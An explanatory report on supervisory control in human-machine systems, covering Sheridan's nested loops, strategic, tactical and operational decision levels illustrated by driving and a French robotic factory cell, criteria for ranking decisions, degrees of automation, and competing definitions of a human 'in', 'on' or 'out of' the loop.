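# Humans and machines at different levels of decision in supervisory control

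## Supervisory control and its levels of decision

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person intermittently instructs and monitors a machine, and the machine itself closes the control loop on some process. A control loop is a repeating cycle: measure the state of the process, compare it with a target, act to shrink the difference, measure again. A thermostat closes such a loop on the temperature of a room. The person who sets the thermostat belongs to a slower loop, in which she feels cold one evening, turns the dial and finds out by morning whether that was enough. People who run power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, spacecraft and factory robots do much of their work from that outer position. They set goals, plans or limits, the machine makes the faster decisions that carry these out, and so the two decide at different levels of one hierarchy. (In the process industries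 the phrase often has a narrower sense, the plant-wide monitoring of many separate controllers from one control room.)

### Two loops

The standard definition of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) trace his interest to space flight in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer on automated air defence for the US Army. Communication between the ground and a distant spacecraft can lag by minutes or hours. A controller who steered the craft by hand would be correcting a position it had already left, and would see the effect of each correction only after a further delay. Sheridan proposed dividing the control intelligence between the people on the ground and the systems on board. The on-board computer handles whatever needs quick feedback, while the controller sends whole tasks and waits for reports. The delay still limits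 how fast the controller can assign tasks, but it is no longer part of the feedback loop that keeps the craft stable.

In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US National Research Council workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more operators set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as motors and valves). The broad sense also includes a computer that only translates, either by condensing raw data into a readable display or by expanding a short command into detailed control actions without using feedback to correct them.

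The operator may be unable to tell a computer that closes the control loop from one that only expands her commands, because everything she sees and does passes through the computer in either case. The difference matters a good deal for levels of decision, because a computer that closes the loop can act on new information under only a blanket authorisation and so decides things her instruction left open, whereas one that expands commands decides very little. The sentence Hawley and colleagues quote from Sheridan's 1992 book is looser on this point, since it requires only a computer that "interconnects" with the process.

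The term "supervisory" rests on an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divided the machine's side into two kinds of computer. A human-interactive computer takes the operator's commands, shows her the state of the system and may offer advice. One or more task-interactive computers work below it, each controlling part of the process, and he compared these to "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots". The operator and the human-interactive computer form the high-level loop, and each task-interactive computer forms a low-level loop with the process. One operator can have many low-level loops under her, which Sheridan and Hennessy treat as a basic feature of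 the design.

Supervisory control does not need to be elaborate. For example, an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in can press the "door open" button to override the relays that close the door automatically.

### The person's five roles

Once the computer controls the inner loop, the human operator keeps five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Planning means working out what the machine should do, including the subgoals that serve the overall goal. The operator then teaches the computer (Sheridan and Hennessy say "instructs") by turning the plan into commands or programs that it can run. While it runs them, she monitors by dividing her attention among displays and making small changes to set points, the target values that the automatic controllers hold. If something goes wrong, or a task has to stop early, she intervenes by breaking into the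 automatic loop, giving new instructions or taking over by hand. She learns from all of this by building a better mental model of how the process behaves, so she can plan better next time. Sheridan's March 1984 paper lists a sixth item, discovering when the machine has failed or finished, which could also count as part of monitoring.

The operator's roles form three nested loops that repeat at different rates. Monitoring repeats at very short intervals, since an odd reading prompts another look. Intervening leads back to teaching, because an operator who has intervened usually has to program a new target for the process. The longest loop runs from learning back to planning, because the operator has to see how one plan turned out before she can improve the next. In all three loops, she works intermittently and relies more on thinking than on perceptual and manual skill.

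### Between manual control and full automation

Under manual control, the operator works the actuators directly and sees the result, either on the process itself or on instruments. Full automation leaves people nothing to decide while the system runs, although they still have to maintain and supply it. Hawley and colleagues report that Sheridan regarded such all-or-none control as the exception, and systems that leave the operator no function are rare. Sheridan complained that lay people tend to assume every system is either fully manual or fully automatic.

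Hawley and colleagues place supervisory control on a continuum between these extremes, and a system can move along it within a day. A driver who turns on cruise control lets the car regulate its speed but continues to steer. The crew of a Patriot air defence battery can switch from semi-automatic to automatic engagement when a ballistic missile approaches, and switch back afterwards.

Sheridan and Hennessy argued in 1984 for keeping a person in the arrangement because people did far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances, partly because nobody could write equations for either the system or the criteria for controlling it well. Nuclear power plants showed one way of dividing the work. In an extreme abnormality, electronics triggered the main safeguards, which had to happen at once, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators managed less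 threatening failures entirely themselves. The claim that people performed better applies to the computers of 1984, but the point about criteria that are hard to write down has held up better and comes up again in the factory described below.

### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

Sheridan's two loops separate fast control from slow supervision, but they don't specify which kinds of decision belong to each. To classify these decisions, researchers on human-machine systems use a scheme from the study of driving. The Dutch psychologist John Michon divided the driver's task into three levels in a 1985 critical review of models of driver behaviour. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) notes that he was citing his own inaugural lecture of 1971.

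| Level | What the decision settles | Name in driving | Typical time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | What to achieve | Navigation | Minutes or more, often fixed for a whole trip | Going by car, and by which route |
| Tactical | Which manoeuvre serves that aim | Guidance | Seconds, with constant updating | Accepting a gap in traffic |
| Operational | How to carry the manoeuvre out | Control | Moment by moment, during the action | Turning the wheel, changing gear |

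The names in the middle column are Sheridan's, and Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, lists them alongside the strategic, tactical and operational levels. The German engineer Donges had published a nearly identical division in 1982, with "stabilisation" in place of "control". The strategic and tactical time scales come from *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), which applies the scheme to drivers who use a touchscreen on the road. A driver who pulls over before typing in an address has made a strategic decision. If she keeps driving but waits until she is past a busy junction, the decision is tactical. If she is already typing and spends less time on the screen as traffic gets heavier, the adjustment is operational. This adjustment follows from decisions at the other two levels, because she has already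 decided to use the screen on this trip and at this moment.

The levels operate at the same time. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006) describes driving as a changing set of basic tasks that the driver must integrate and interleave, so a route decision may come up halfway through a lane change. Researchers still disagree about what makes one level higher than another. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) orders the levels by complexity, with strategic decisions the most complex, while other accounts emphasize time.

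In Michon's model, one driver makes all three kinds of decision, so his levels describe the task without specifying who or what performs each part. This makes them useful for supervisory control, where a designer has to decide how to divide the task between person and machine. In the scheme of *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the user determines the strategic tasks and the automation takes over the tactical and operational ones. The engineering society SAE makes the same division. As *How to Drive* (2024) explains, SAE's "dynamic driving task" covers every real-time operational and tactical function needed to drive in traffic and excludes the strategic functions. Cruise control takes over only a single operational task and leaves the rest to the driver. Calling a car "supervised" therefore means only that the person decides at some level above the machine's.

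### The HUMANISM cell

In a factory cell in Valenciennes, in northern France, the division falls between the tactical and operational levels. Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues (2021), in *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0*, used the cell for experiments within HUMANISM, a project funded by the French national research agency. The cell has seven manufacturing robots linked by conveyors, and six shuttles that carry products between them. One robot loads new products onto the shuttles and unloads finished ones, and the other six do the manufacturing. Two mobile robots drive around the cell to bring raw materials and take finished goods away.

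Only the mobile robots are physical in these experiments. The rest runs as a digital twin, a software counterpart of a real teaching cell at the local university. The researchers project an image of the cell onto a wooden structure, and the robots move around the structure.

At the strategic level, an industrial manager supplies a production plan with the number of products of each type the cell must make. There are three types, "L", "T" and "I", and each needs its own set of operations. At the tactical level, a human supervisor analyses the plan, changes it if necessary and sends orders down. She also deals with unexpected events and follows performance indicators from the cell so that she can revise her decisions while it runs.

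At the operational level, products organise themselves using potential fields, without a central dispatcher. Each manufacturing robot emits a field, a digital signal that the software representing each product can read. The signal's value depends on the robot's current queue and state, and a higher value attracts products more strongly. Suppose a product next needs an operation that two robots can perform, and three products are waiting at one robot while the other is free. The free robot emits the higher value, so the product's shuttle goes there. That robot now has a queue, so its field weakens, and the next product may go to the other robot. This spreads the work across the robots without anyone computing a schedule, and redistributes it within moments if a robot slows down.

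Although the routing is quick and adaptable, the designers wanted a supervisor because self-organisation did not sufficiently guarantee that the cell would meet its production target, especially after a disturbance. For example, the "T" product needs a slow operation that only one robot can perform. If that robot breaks down, the fields cannot direct the product to another, and somebody has to decide which products to make in the meantime.

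Energy raises a different difficulty because the cell has to keep its total power consumption under a limit. That total depends on all the robots at once, whereas each field reflects the queue and state of one robot. Habib and colleagues describe such global constraints as hard to build into a self-organising system. Their reasoning is close to the 1984 argument that the person stays because the machine's rules leave out some of what counts as good performance.

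The supervisor can weaken the field of a robot that draws a lot of power, postpone the products that need it, or reschedule production around a breakdown. An assistance system lets her simulate new field strengths before she applies them, which is the sort of "what would happen if" aid that Sheridan and Hennessy had hoped computers would give operators. Weakening a field changes the conditions under which all the products choose their next robot, but each product still makes the choice itself.

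People and machines can both decide at more than one level, so this report distinguishes levels from layers. A *level* is a decision's place (strategic, tactical or operational) in one agent's hierarchy. A *layer* is a human level and the matching machine level taken together, with any channel between them. The mobile robots in the cell show why both terms are needed. The supervisor can click on a point on a map and leave the operational decisions to the robot, which finds its own way there, or she can make those decisions herself by steering it with a joystick. When she switches from the map to the joystick, she moves to the operational level of her own hierarchy, but the operational layer stays the same because it contains both her steering and the robot's.

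## What makes one decision higher than another

The supervisor who switches from the map to the joystick keeps her rank and controls the same robot. She may spend longer steering than she would have spent choosing a point on the map, so it is not obvious why steering is the lower decision. Writers on hierarchical control have used at least five criteria for calling one decision higher than another: it has a longer time scale, is more abstract, covers more of the system, comes from someone with authority over the other decision maker, or sets the goal that the other decision serves.

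In everyday cases the five criteria give the same ranking, so most authors never have to choose between them. The manager's production plan ranks above the routing of one product because it extends further into the future, leaves out more detail, concerns the whole cell, comes from someone with more authority, and gives the routing its purpose. The criteria give conflicting rankings for more unusual decisions, such as an emergency stop.

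### Strata, layers and echelons

In *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel Systems* (1970), the systems theorists Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara kept "level" as a generic term and gave separate names to three things it could mean. According to Zaidi's *On the Generation of Multilevel Distributed Intelligence Systems Using Petri Nets* (1991), a stratum is a level of description or abstraction, a layer is a level of decision complexity, and an echelon is a level in an organisation.

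Zaidi illustrates strata with his own university, which one can describe as a set of schools, a set of departments or a set of staff. Each unit in a coarser description groups units from the next finer one. Moving between descriptions changes the amount of detail and does not involve anyone giving or receiving orders.

Layers divide a single decision problem. *Hierarchies in Production Management and Control* (Libosvar, 1988) describes an early controller by Eckman and Lefkowitz with four layers. The lowest layer holds an industrial process at its operating point, and the second calculates that point. The third adjusts the model used in the calculation to fit the process's recent behaviour. At the top layer, people can change the criteria or the structure of the models.

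Echelons require several decision units, with one coordinating the others. *Views on the Subject of Multilevel Control* (Lefkowitz, 1975) uses the example of a steel works, where the control unit for the hot strip mill coordinates separate controllers for the slab yard, the reheating furnace and the rolling mill. The hot strip mill in turn belongs to a group of mills under the unit for steel processing.

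A layer in the 1970 sense is a step in one decision problem, whoever solves it, so it is close to a "level" in the strategic, tactical and operational sense. It is easily confused with the layer defined earlier, which pairs a human level with the matching machine level. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* (2025) uses "layer" in the paired sense, as do many recent models of human-machine cooperation.

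### Time scale

Lefkowitz also describes a hierarchy based entirely on time, in which each layer acts at longer average intervals than the layer below. He applies it to a distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. On the scale of seconds, controllers adjust valves to hold the flows of heat and returning liquid at their set points. On the scale of minutes, they revise those set points to keep the temperatures in the column on target. The temperature targets change hourly, mainly to keep the product pure enough, and the target purity changes daily with profits and market conditions. The optimization model is refitted weekly, and the column is shut down for cleaning monthly. Lefkowitz concedes that much of this classification is arbitrary.

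The management theorist Elliott Jaques also ordered the layers of a firm by time. According to *Hierarchical Layering*, he found that the boundaries between real managerial layers fall at time spans of one day, three months, one year, two years, five years, ten years and twenty years. A driver's choice of route, which is strategic in Michon's scheme, would fall below the one-day boundary. Time can therefore rank decisions within one system at best, since a few minutes may be a long time when driving a car but a very short time when managing a company.

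Even within one system, a "longer time scale" can mean that a decision takes longer to make, concerns a more distant future or comes up less often. An emergency stop shows the difference between these meanings. Suppose a worker sees a colleague's hand near a gripper and hits the button within a second, thinking only of the next moment. Her decision is operational if judged by speed or foresight, although it cancels the manager's production plan for the day.

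How often a decision is made is a better measure of its level, because emergency stops are rare. Libosvar describes a two-layer design by Forestier and Varaiya in which a supervisor chooses a new strategy only when the process reaches one of a set of boundary states. The supervisor has no fixed schedule, but it makes decisions less often than the regulator below it. But a rare decision can also be a low-level one, such as how to turn the wheel to correct a skid, which a driver may have to do only once in ten years.

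The distillation column has the same problem. A shutdown for cleaning is at the top of Lefkowitz's hierarchy because it happens about once a month. A shutdown for a leak might take seconds to decide and follow no schedule, but it would also leave the lower controllers with set points that no longer serve any purpose.

### Abstraction and intelligence

Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, explains abstraction with a water supply fed by reservoirs of different sizes. The top layer plans a year ahead using a model that omits the small and medium reservoirs or lumps them together. The intermediate layer plans a month in more detail, and the lowest layer works out today's outflow from every reservoir. Findeisen points out that the layers would make little sense without this simplification. A top layer with the full model would already have calculated each day's outflows for the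 whole year, and the lower layers would only repeat the calculation.

Abstraction is a good reason for a designer to want several levels, but it is a poor test of which decision is higher, because anyone can describe the same decision more or less abstractly. "Make fewer T products this afternoon" and "weaken the field of the robot that does the slow operation" may be descriptions of the same supervisor's order at different strata. A higher unit also does not always need a more abstract model. Libosvar notes that a coordinator can do without an aggregate model of the plant, since its task is to coordinate the units below.

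Saridis and Valavanis (1988), in *Analytical design of intelligent machines*, divide the control of robots that need little supervision into three levels, organization, coordination and execution, and order them by the principle of "increasing precision with decreasing intelligence". At the top the machine reasons in general terms about what to do, and at the bottom it controls its motors exactly, with hardly any reasoning. Saridis, in *Analytic formulation of the principle of increasing precision with decreasing intelligence*, treats this as the fundamental principle of the field and states it mathematically. In a second 1988 paper, Saridis and Valavanis propose entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as a common scale for all three levels, so that designing the machine becomes a problem of finding the arrangement with the least total entropy.

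Saridis's principle suits many robots, but it fails as a test of level in both directions. The plan at the top of the Valenciennes hierarchy is an exact count of L, T and I products, and pressing an emergency button takes almost no intelligence. Steering through a crowded street can need far more computation than finding the shortest route on a map. Saridis offered the principle as a rule for distributing abilities within a machine, and one decision can be higher than another without requiring much of either ability.

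### Scope and authority

In their work on air defence, Hawley and colleagues follow Hopkin in distinguishing tactical from strategic control by scope. An operator in tactical control deals intensively with individual objects, such as one approaching aircraft. In strategic control, she adjusts global aspects of the process so that the individual engagements have the right outcomes.

The scope of a decision can mean what it is about or how much it ends up affecting, but neither is a reliable test of its level. If a driver overtaking a cyclist turns the wheel slightly too far and hits him, the trip is over and the consequences may last for years. Her steering was still operational, because it was part of carrying out the overtaking manoeuvre. Abandoning the trip and calling an ambulance is a strategic decision, but she makes it after the collision and because of it. What a decision is about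 is no more reliable. In the factory cell, a supervisor who weakens one robot's field makes a higher decision than the software that routes a product, even though she is dealing with one robot and the software may be comparing two.

Echelons rank decision makers by authority. In Zaidi's models, one decision maker can send another an assessment of the situation, a result, a signal that starts the other's task, or a command, and only a command puts the two in different echelons. Theorists disagree about how much this authority includes. Zaidi reports that Mesarovic and colleagues counted priority of action, or a right of intervention, among the features of every hierarchy, while Findeisen holds that higher units define tasks and coordinate the lower units but "do not override their decisions".

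Authority belongs to the person or unit that decides, and one person can decide at several levels. If the industrial manager operated the cell's joystick herself, she would be making operational decisions with a manager's authority. Conversely, a factory may allow the most junior worker on the line to press the emergency stop and so halt a plan she has no authority to write.

### Setting another decision's goal

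Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* orders goals by what they are for. To survive, a person needs enough water, so she decides to drink a glass of it. To do that she has to bring the glass to her lips, and to do that she has to keep her hand steady. Each goal is the reason for the next one down. Lefkowitz's equation for his control layers has the same structure:

mᵢ = Fᵢ(mᵢ₊₁, xᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the decision at layer i, xᵢ is the information available at that layer, and Fᵢ is the calculation or rule of thumb that produces the decision. The calculation takes the decision from the layer above, mᵢ₊₁, as given. Events at lower layers also affect decisions at higher ones, but Lefkowitz assumes that this influence is weak enough that each layer can work with averages of what the lower layers do.

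By this criterion, the steering error is a low-level decision because it set no goal for anything else, while the emergency stop is a high-level one because it takes away the purpose of every routing and machining decision in the cell. The worker who presses the button decides at the strategic level, if only for a second and whatever her rank. If production later resumes on the same plan, she has only suspended it, and her decision is better called tactical. When a light barrier stops the robots with nobody near the button, the relay sets the goal for the motors, but the engineers who installed it had already decided when it should do so.

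The limit on the cell's power consumption is harder to place. It tells no robot what to make and no product where to go, so it is not a goal in the usual sense. Yet the supervisor weakens fields and postpones products in order to stay under it. The criterion has to include limits as well as goals, and a little notation shows how. Suppose that a decision consists of choosing an option a from a permitted set A so as to maximize some measure of success J:

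choose a in A to maximize J(a)

A higher decision changes a lower decision's criterion for judging options (J) or its set of available options (A). The production plan supplies the supervisor's J, because she judges her options by whether the cell will meet its target. The power limit removes some options from her A.

Without a further restriction, anything that interferes with a decision would count as higher than it. For example, when one product joins a robot's queue, the next product may go to another robot. The first product's choice changes the information the second acts on, but not the operation it needs or the robots it may use, so neither choice is higher. A robot breakdown does remove an option, but it is not a higher decision because nobody decided it.

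One decision is higher than another if it sets or changes the other's aim or limits and the other doesn't do the same to it. This ranking carries down a chain, so if the plan sets the supervisor's aim and the supervisor sets limits for the products, the plan is also higher than the products' routing. Many pairs of decisions are unranked, such as those of two products choosing robots at the same moment. The plan and the power limit are also unranked as long as whoever sets one doesn't take the other into account.

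The names strategic, tactical and operational mark positions in such a chain. A strategic decision takes its aim from no other decision in the system, and an operational decision sets no aim for another. Tactical decisions lie between them, sometimes at several levels, as in the distillation column with its six layers. Where the chain ends depends on how detailed the description of the system is. For the engineer who builds the shuttles, there are motor-control decisions below the routing, but in a description of the whole cell these are just part of the shuttle's movement.

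The goal criterion does not cover every decision that might be called higher. In the distillation column, Lefkowitz places the position of the feed tray, where the mixture enters, among the daily decisions. Moving the tray changes the equipment that the faster controllers work with, but it does not set their goals or limit what they may do. It can be called a higher decision only because it is made less often than theirs.

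Libosvar's survey distinguishes two kinds of hierarchy. In a functional hierarchy, the higher layers act only on the layers below them. In a multi-horizon hierarchy, every layer acts directly on the process, and the higher layers control its slower aspects. Time is a reasonable criterion for the second kind. Supervisory control is closer to the first, because the person works mainly through the machine, so the goal criterion suits it better. Higher decisions still usually involve a longer time scale, a coarser model and a wider scope, so these are useful signs of a decision's level.

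### Skill, rule and knowledge

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour that look like levels, especially since diagrams usually stack them. Hawley and colleagues use them as a "supervisory control taxonomy". Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control once a person has formed an intention, as when a practised operator types a command. In rule-based behaviour, the operator consciously follows a stored rule, which she may have learned from experience or from a colleague, or worked out for herself. In knowledge-based behaviour, she has no rule for the situation and has to reason from her goal and her understanding of the system.

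Hawley and colleagues use Rasmussen's categories to divide the work. The operator keeps the knowledge-based part, the machine takes most of the skill-based part, and they share the rule-based part. But the categories describe how a person arrives at a decision, so this division only looks like one between a person at the strategic level and a machine below her. Hawley and colleagues observe that an experienced operator may do automatically what a beginner does by consciously following a rule. If the categories were levels of decision, practice would move the operator down the hierarchy even though she kept making the same decisions.

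A driver can make a strategic choice by habit, as when she takes her usual road to work. The same driver, on ice for the first time, may have to reason out an operational choice, such as which way to turn the wheel.

The distinction affects which decisions a designer thinks a machine can make. Hawley and colleagues suggested that knowledge-based work belongs to people by definition, and they cited a 1997 remark that automated planning and decision making were still rare. That remark described the machines of the time, and it gives no reason to expect that machines will always stay at the lower levels or that the upper levels will always need hard thinking.

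### Level, stage and degree of automation

*Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* notes that models of human-machine cooperation differ mainly in how abstract the task is, how conscious the behaviour is, and whether they include the cycle from perception to action. Combining such things in a single ranking is risky. In *Valid models require defined levels*, Bahill, Szidarovszky and colleagues describe mixing elements from different levels as a common modelling mistake, and point out that each aspect of a system has its own levels. For supervisory control, it helps to distinguish between the level of a decision, the stage it has reached, and how much of the work a machine does.

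In a 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided any decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and acting. A driver who wants to overtake looks at the oncoming traffic, estimates whether the gap is long enough, decides to go and pulls out. She goes through the same stages at the strategic level when she plans a trip: she looks up the traffic, compares journey times, chooses a road and sets off.

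Selecting and acting are stages of the same decision, so they are at the same level, even though the selection determines what the driver does. The acting stage only carries out what she has selected. If something is still open, such as how sharply to turn the wheel as she pulls out, settling it is a new decision, one level down, with four stages of its own. The acting stage of an upper decision therefore often consists of starting lower ones. The model of a decision maker in Zaidi's work, which comes from his thesis director Alexander Levis, shows how a lower decision receives input from an upper one. One of its five stages, just before the response, is for interpreting commands from other decision makers.

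The third axis goes back to a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Hawley and colleagues give a later version, adapted from Sheridan's 1992 book, which in paraphrase runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the operator does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set down to a few.
4. It suggests a single action.
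5. It carries out the suggestion if the operator approves.
6. It gives her a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. It acts automatically and always informs her afterwards.
8. It acts and informs her only if she asks.
9. It acts, and the computer itself determines whether to inform her.
10. It does everything and ignores her.

The scale deals almost entirely with selecting and acting. A machine that collects and filters all the data but leaves the choice entirely to the operator would score 1, even though it had done much of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore let the degree of automation vary from stage to stage. They wanted designers to set it only after considering factors such as how reliable the automation is and what happens when it fails. They argued that designers should sometimes keep the operator active even if full automation would in theory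 perform better.

The level of a decision and the degree to which it is automated vary independently. Most authors call the ten points "levels of automation", which suggests that the two are connected, so "degree of automation" is a clearer term. A navigation system may list three routes for the driver (point 3) or start guiding her along one unless she cancels it in time (point 6), but the choice of route is strategic in both cases. Anti-lock brakes work near the top of the scale, although braking is an operational decision.

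### The factory cell as a grid

Crossing three levels with four stages gives twelve places where a designer can divide the work between person and machine. For the Valenciennes cell, the grid looks like this:

| Level | Gathering information | Analysing it | Selecting an option | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Manager collects orders and stock figures | Manager works out what the cell needs to make | Manager fixes the number of L, T and I products | Manager gives the plan to the supervisor |
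| Tactical | Software supplies performance indicators, and the supervisor follows them | Supervisor compares the plan with the state of the cell, and an assistance system simulates new field strengths | Supervisor decides which products to postpone or which field to weaken | Supervisor sends the order, and software applies it |
| Operational | Each product's software reads the fields of the robots | The software compares their strengths | The software picks the robot with the strongest field for the next operation | A shuttle carries the product there, and the robot does the work |

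The first two entries in the strategic row are assumptions about what any production plan requires. The rest follows Habib and colleagues' description.

The operational row is almost entirely automatic and falls between points 7 and 10 of the scale, depending on how much the software reports to the supervisor. In the tactical row, the degree of automation varies by stage. The machine gathers most of the information and does part of the analysis, but selection stays at point 1 because the simulation only runs the supervisor's own "what if" scenarios and proposes no options. A single number for "the automation of the cell" would hide these differences, as well as the fact that operational decisions about the mobile robots move from the software to the supervisor each time she picks up the joystick.

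Pacaux-Lemoine and Itoh (2015), in *Towards Vertical and Horizontal Extension of Shared Control Concept*, use the same two axes to extend the idea of shared control, in which human and machine act on the same task at the same time. They note that research on shared control usually deals only with the action itself, typically as in haptic shared control, where a driver can feel through the steering wheel what the assistance system is doing or is about to do. They propose a horizontal extension, along a row of the grid, so that human and machine share all the functions from gathering information to acting, and a vertical extension, along a column, to the strategic, tactical and operational levels. They hypothesize that cooperation becomes safer, more efficient and more comfortable as the partners share more of the problem solving.

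The 2015 abstract clearly describes stages as horizontal and levels as vertical. A 2019 framework paper by Flemisch and colleagues reportedly reverses these directions. Other fields have their own conventions. *Temporal Hierarchy of Decision Making to Manage the Production System*, an older working paper on factory planning, uses vertical planes to separate the time horizons and horizontal planes to group the subproblems within each horizon.

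## Which loop the human is in

In the Valenciennes factory cell, the supervisor weakens a robot's field, watches the performance indicators and adjusts the field again, so she is in a loop at the tactical level. She is not in the routing loop, in which each product picks its next robot, so the term "human in the loop" applies to the cell's field strengths but not to its routing.

The case for naming the level rests on three claims: a hierarchy contains nested control loops, a person can be in one loop and out of another, and both what can go wrong and what would help depend on the loop. If all three hold, "human in the loop" means little until someone specifies which loop.

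### Loops inside loops

Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of the phrase "out of the loop" in a 1972 US patent for automated aircraft control, where it refers to leaving the controller out while a computer directs the planes. They were writing for a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, whose members had fundamentally different ideas of what "the loop" was.

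For driving, the group settled on three nested loops, one for each of Michon's levels. The innermost, operational loop runs in milliseconds to seconds, the tactical loop in seconds to minutes, and the strategic loop in minutes to hours.

Merat and colleagues stress that the three loops depend heavily on each other when a person drives by hand. A driver who drifts towards the edge of her lane may meet different hazards, and a hazard may make her miss a turn and revise her route. Since she does all of this with one steering wheel and one set of pedals, saying which loop she is in has little practical use until a machine closes one of the loops without her.

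The claim about nested loops holds only for levels that have feedback, meaning that the results of a decision come back to whoever made it in time to affect a later one. Three levels may therefore form fewer than three loops. If the manager in Valenciennes fixed the number of L, T and I products and never heard how many the cell had made, she would have made a strategic decision without being in a strategic loop.

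### In, on and out of the loop

Merat and colleagues define a driver as in the loop when she is "in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation", and on the loop when she is "not in physical control of the vehicle, but monitoring the driving situation". She is out of the loop whenever she is not monitoring, even if she has physical control.

| | Monitoring | Not monitoring |
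|---|---|---|
| **In physical control** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Not in physical control** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

To count as monitoring, a driver must both look at the road and understand what is happening and how it will develop, including what the automated system is doing. Experienced drivers do much of this without conscious effort. Merat and colleagues regard the three states as points on a continuum. For example, if a car steers itself but the driver continuously feels the steering forces through the wheel, she is still in the steering loop to some degree.

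These definitions classify the driver as a whole, and "physical control" covers both operational and tactical functions, from holding a lane to changing it. Suppose a car keeps its lane and changes lanes whenever the driver taps the indicator. She watches the traffic and chooses the moment, but the car steers, so she is on the loop. A driver who watches while her car decides when to overtake is also on the loop. Applying the definitions separately at each level distinguishes the two cases. The driver who taps the indicator is in the tactical loop and on the operational loop, whereas the driver whose car chooses the moment is on both.

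Physical control can't be the criterion at the strategic level, because choosing a destination doesn't involve any. The obvious replacement is decision-making. A person is then in a loop if she makes its decisions and follows their results. She is on the loop if a machine makes the decisions while she follows the results and can intervene. Otherwise she is out of the loop. The 2018 definitions did not include the ability to intervene. A driver behind a wheel and pedals has it anyway, but someone watching a screen in another city may not.

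The level-by-level version also explains a common lapse better. A driver who is thinking about work may keep her lane and her distance but still miss her exit. It is easier to describe her as in the operational loop and out of the strategic one than to say whether she was monitoring "the driving situation", because she was monitoring only part of it.

A person can be in a lower loop and out of a higher one, or the reverse, but the loops are not independent. A driver who gives up steering also loses information that she used for higher decisions, such as how slippery the road feels. In experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, pilots were slower to notice changes in an aircraft's behaviour when they were not controlling it by hand.

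### Approval

In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) give another common definition, in which a system is human-in-the-loop if "no action is taken without the approval of a human". The machine recommends an action, the person evaluates it, and the system carries it out only if she approves. This is point 5 on Sheridan's ten-point scale. They add that actions must come slowly enough for the machine to track the state of the system, and for the person to know that state and evaluate each recommendation. They consider the arrangement suitable for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. In their human-on-the-loop systems, the machine acts independently while the person receives updates and gives guidance. In out-of-the-loop systems, the machine acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance.

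The two sets of definitions can classify the same person differently. An operator who approves a spacecraft's trajectory but has no physical control of it is in the loop by Hobbs and Li's definitions, but at most on the loop by Merat and colleagues' criteria. A driver who steers by hand is in the loop by Merat and colleagues' criteria, although no machine recommends anything for her to approve.

A definition that requires human approval must also specify which level of decision needs it. Read literally, "no action" would include every thruster firing, and no operator could approve each one. She approves the trajectory, and the firings that carry it out proceed without her approval. Anyone who took the rule literally would greatly overestimate how much she had checked. The same ambiguity affects the approval of AI agents' actions, where one click may authorise a single command or a whole plan.

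In some loops, there is no time for a human to approve an action. Hobbs and Li describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. The pilot flies the aircraft while the system tracks its path relative to the ground. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have acted, so that it doesn't interfere with normal flying. Requiring the pilot's consent would defeat the purpose, because by then she is already late. According to Hobbs and Li, the system has saved 13 pilots. It reverses the usual positions at the operational level, with the pilot in the loop and the machine on it.

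### Control loops, information loops and "humanwashing"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "loop". They distinguish a control loop from an information loop. A control loop, such as a thermostat's, normally changes what the system does. An information loop only keeps somebody informed, as when a colleague copies her into an email, and usually nobody expects her to act. A person who reads a plant's status reports all day may be in its information loop but in none of its control loops.

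Their main claim is that most AI decision systems in use today contain no control loop for a person to be in. The information comes from many sources, and the outcome does not routinely flow back to them. Suppose a bank's software scores loan applications and an employee signs every refusal. The data come from the applicant, her employer and a credit agency, but the refusal goes only to the applicant. The employee never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, so she has no feedback to correct her next decision.

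They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when such language is used to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its drawbacks. They also point to a legal incentive, since some rights under EU data protection law cover only fully automated decisions and may not apply if a human has even a nominal role.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. This result counts against the assumption that adding a person always improves a decision. It does not show that human review is useless, because a combination can do worse than its better member and still do better than the other. The claim about missing return paths has less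 evidence. Wilson and colleagues argue for it from the structure of such systems and propose studies of real deployments as future work.

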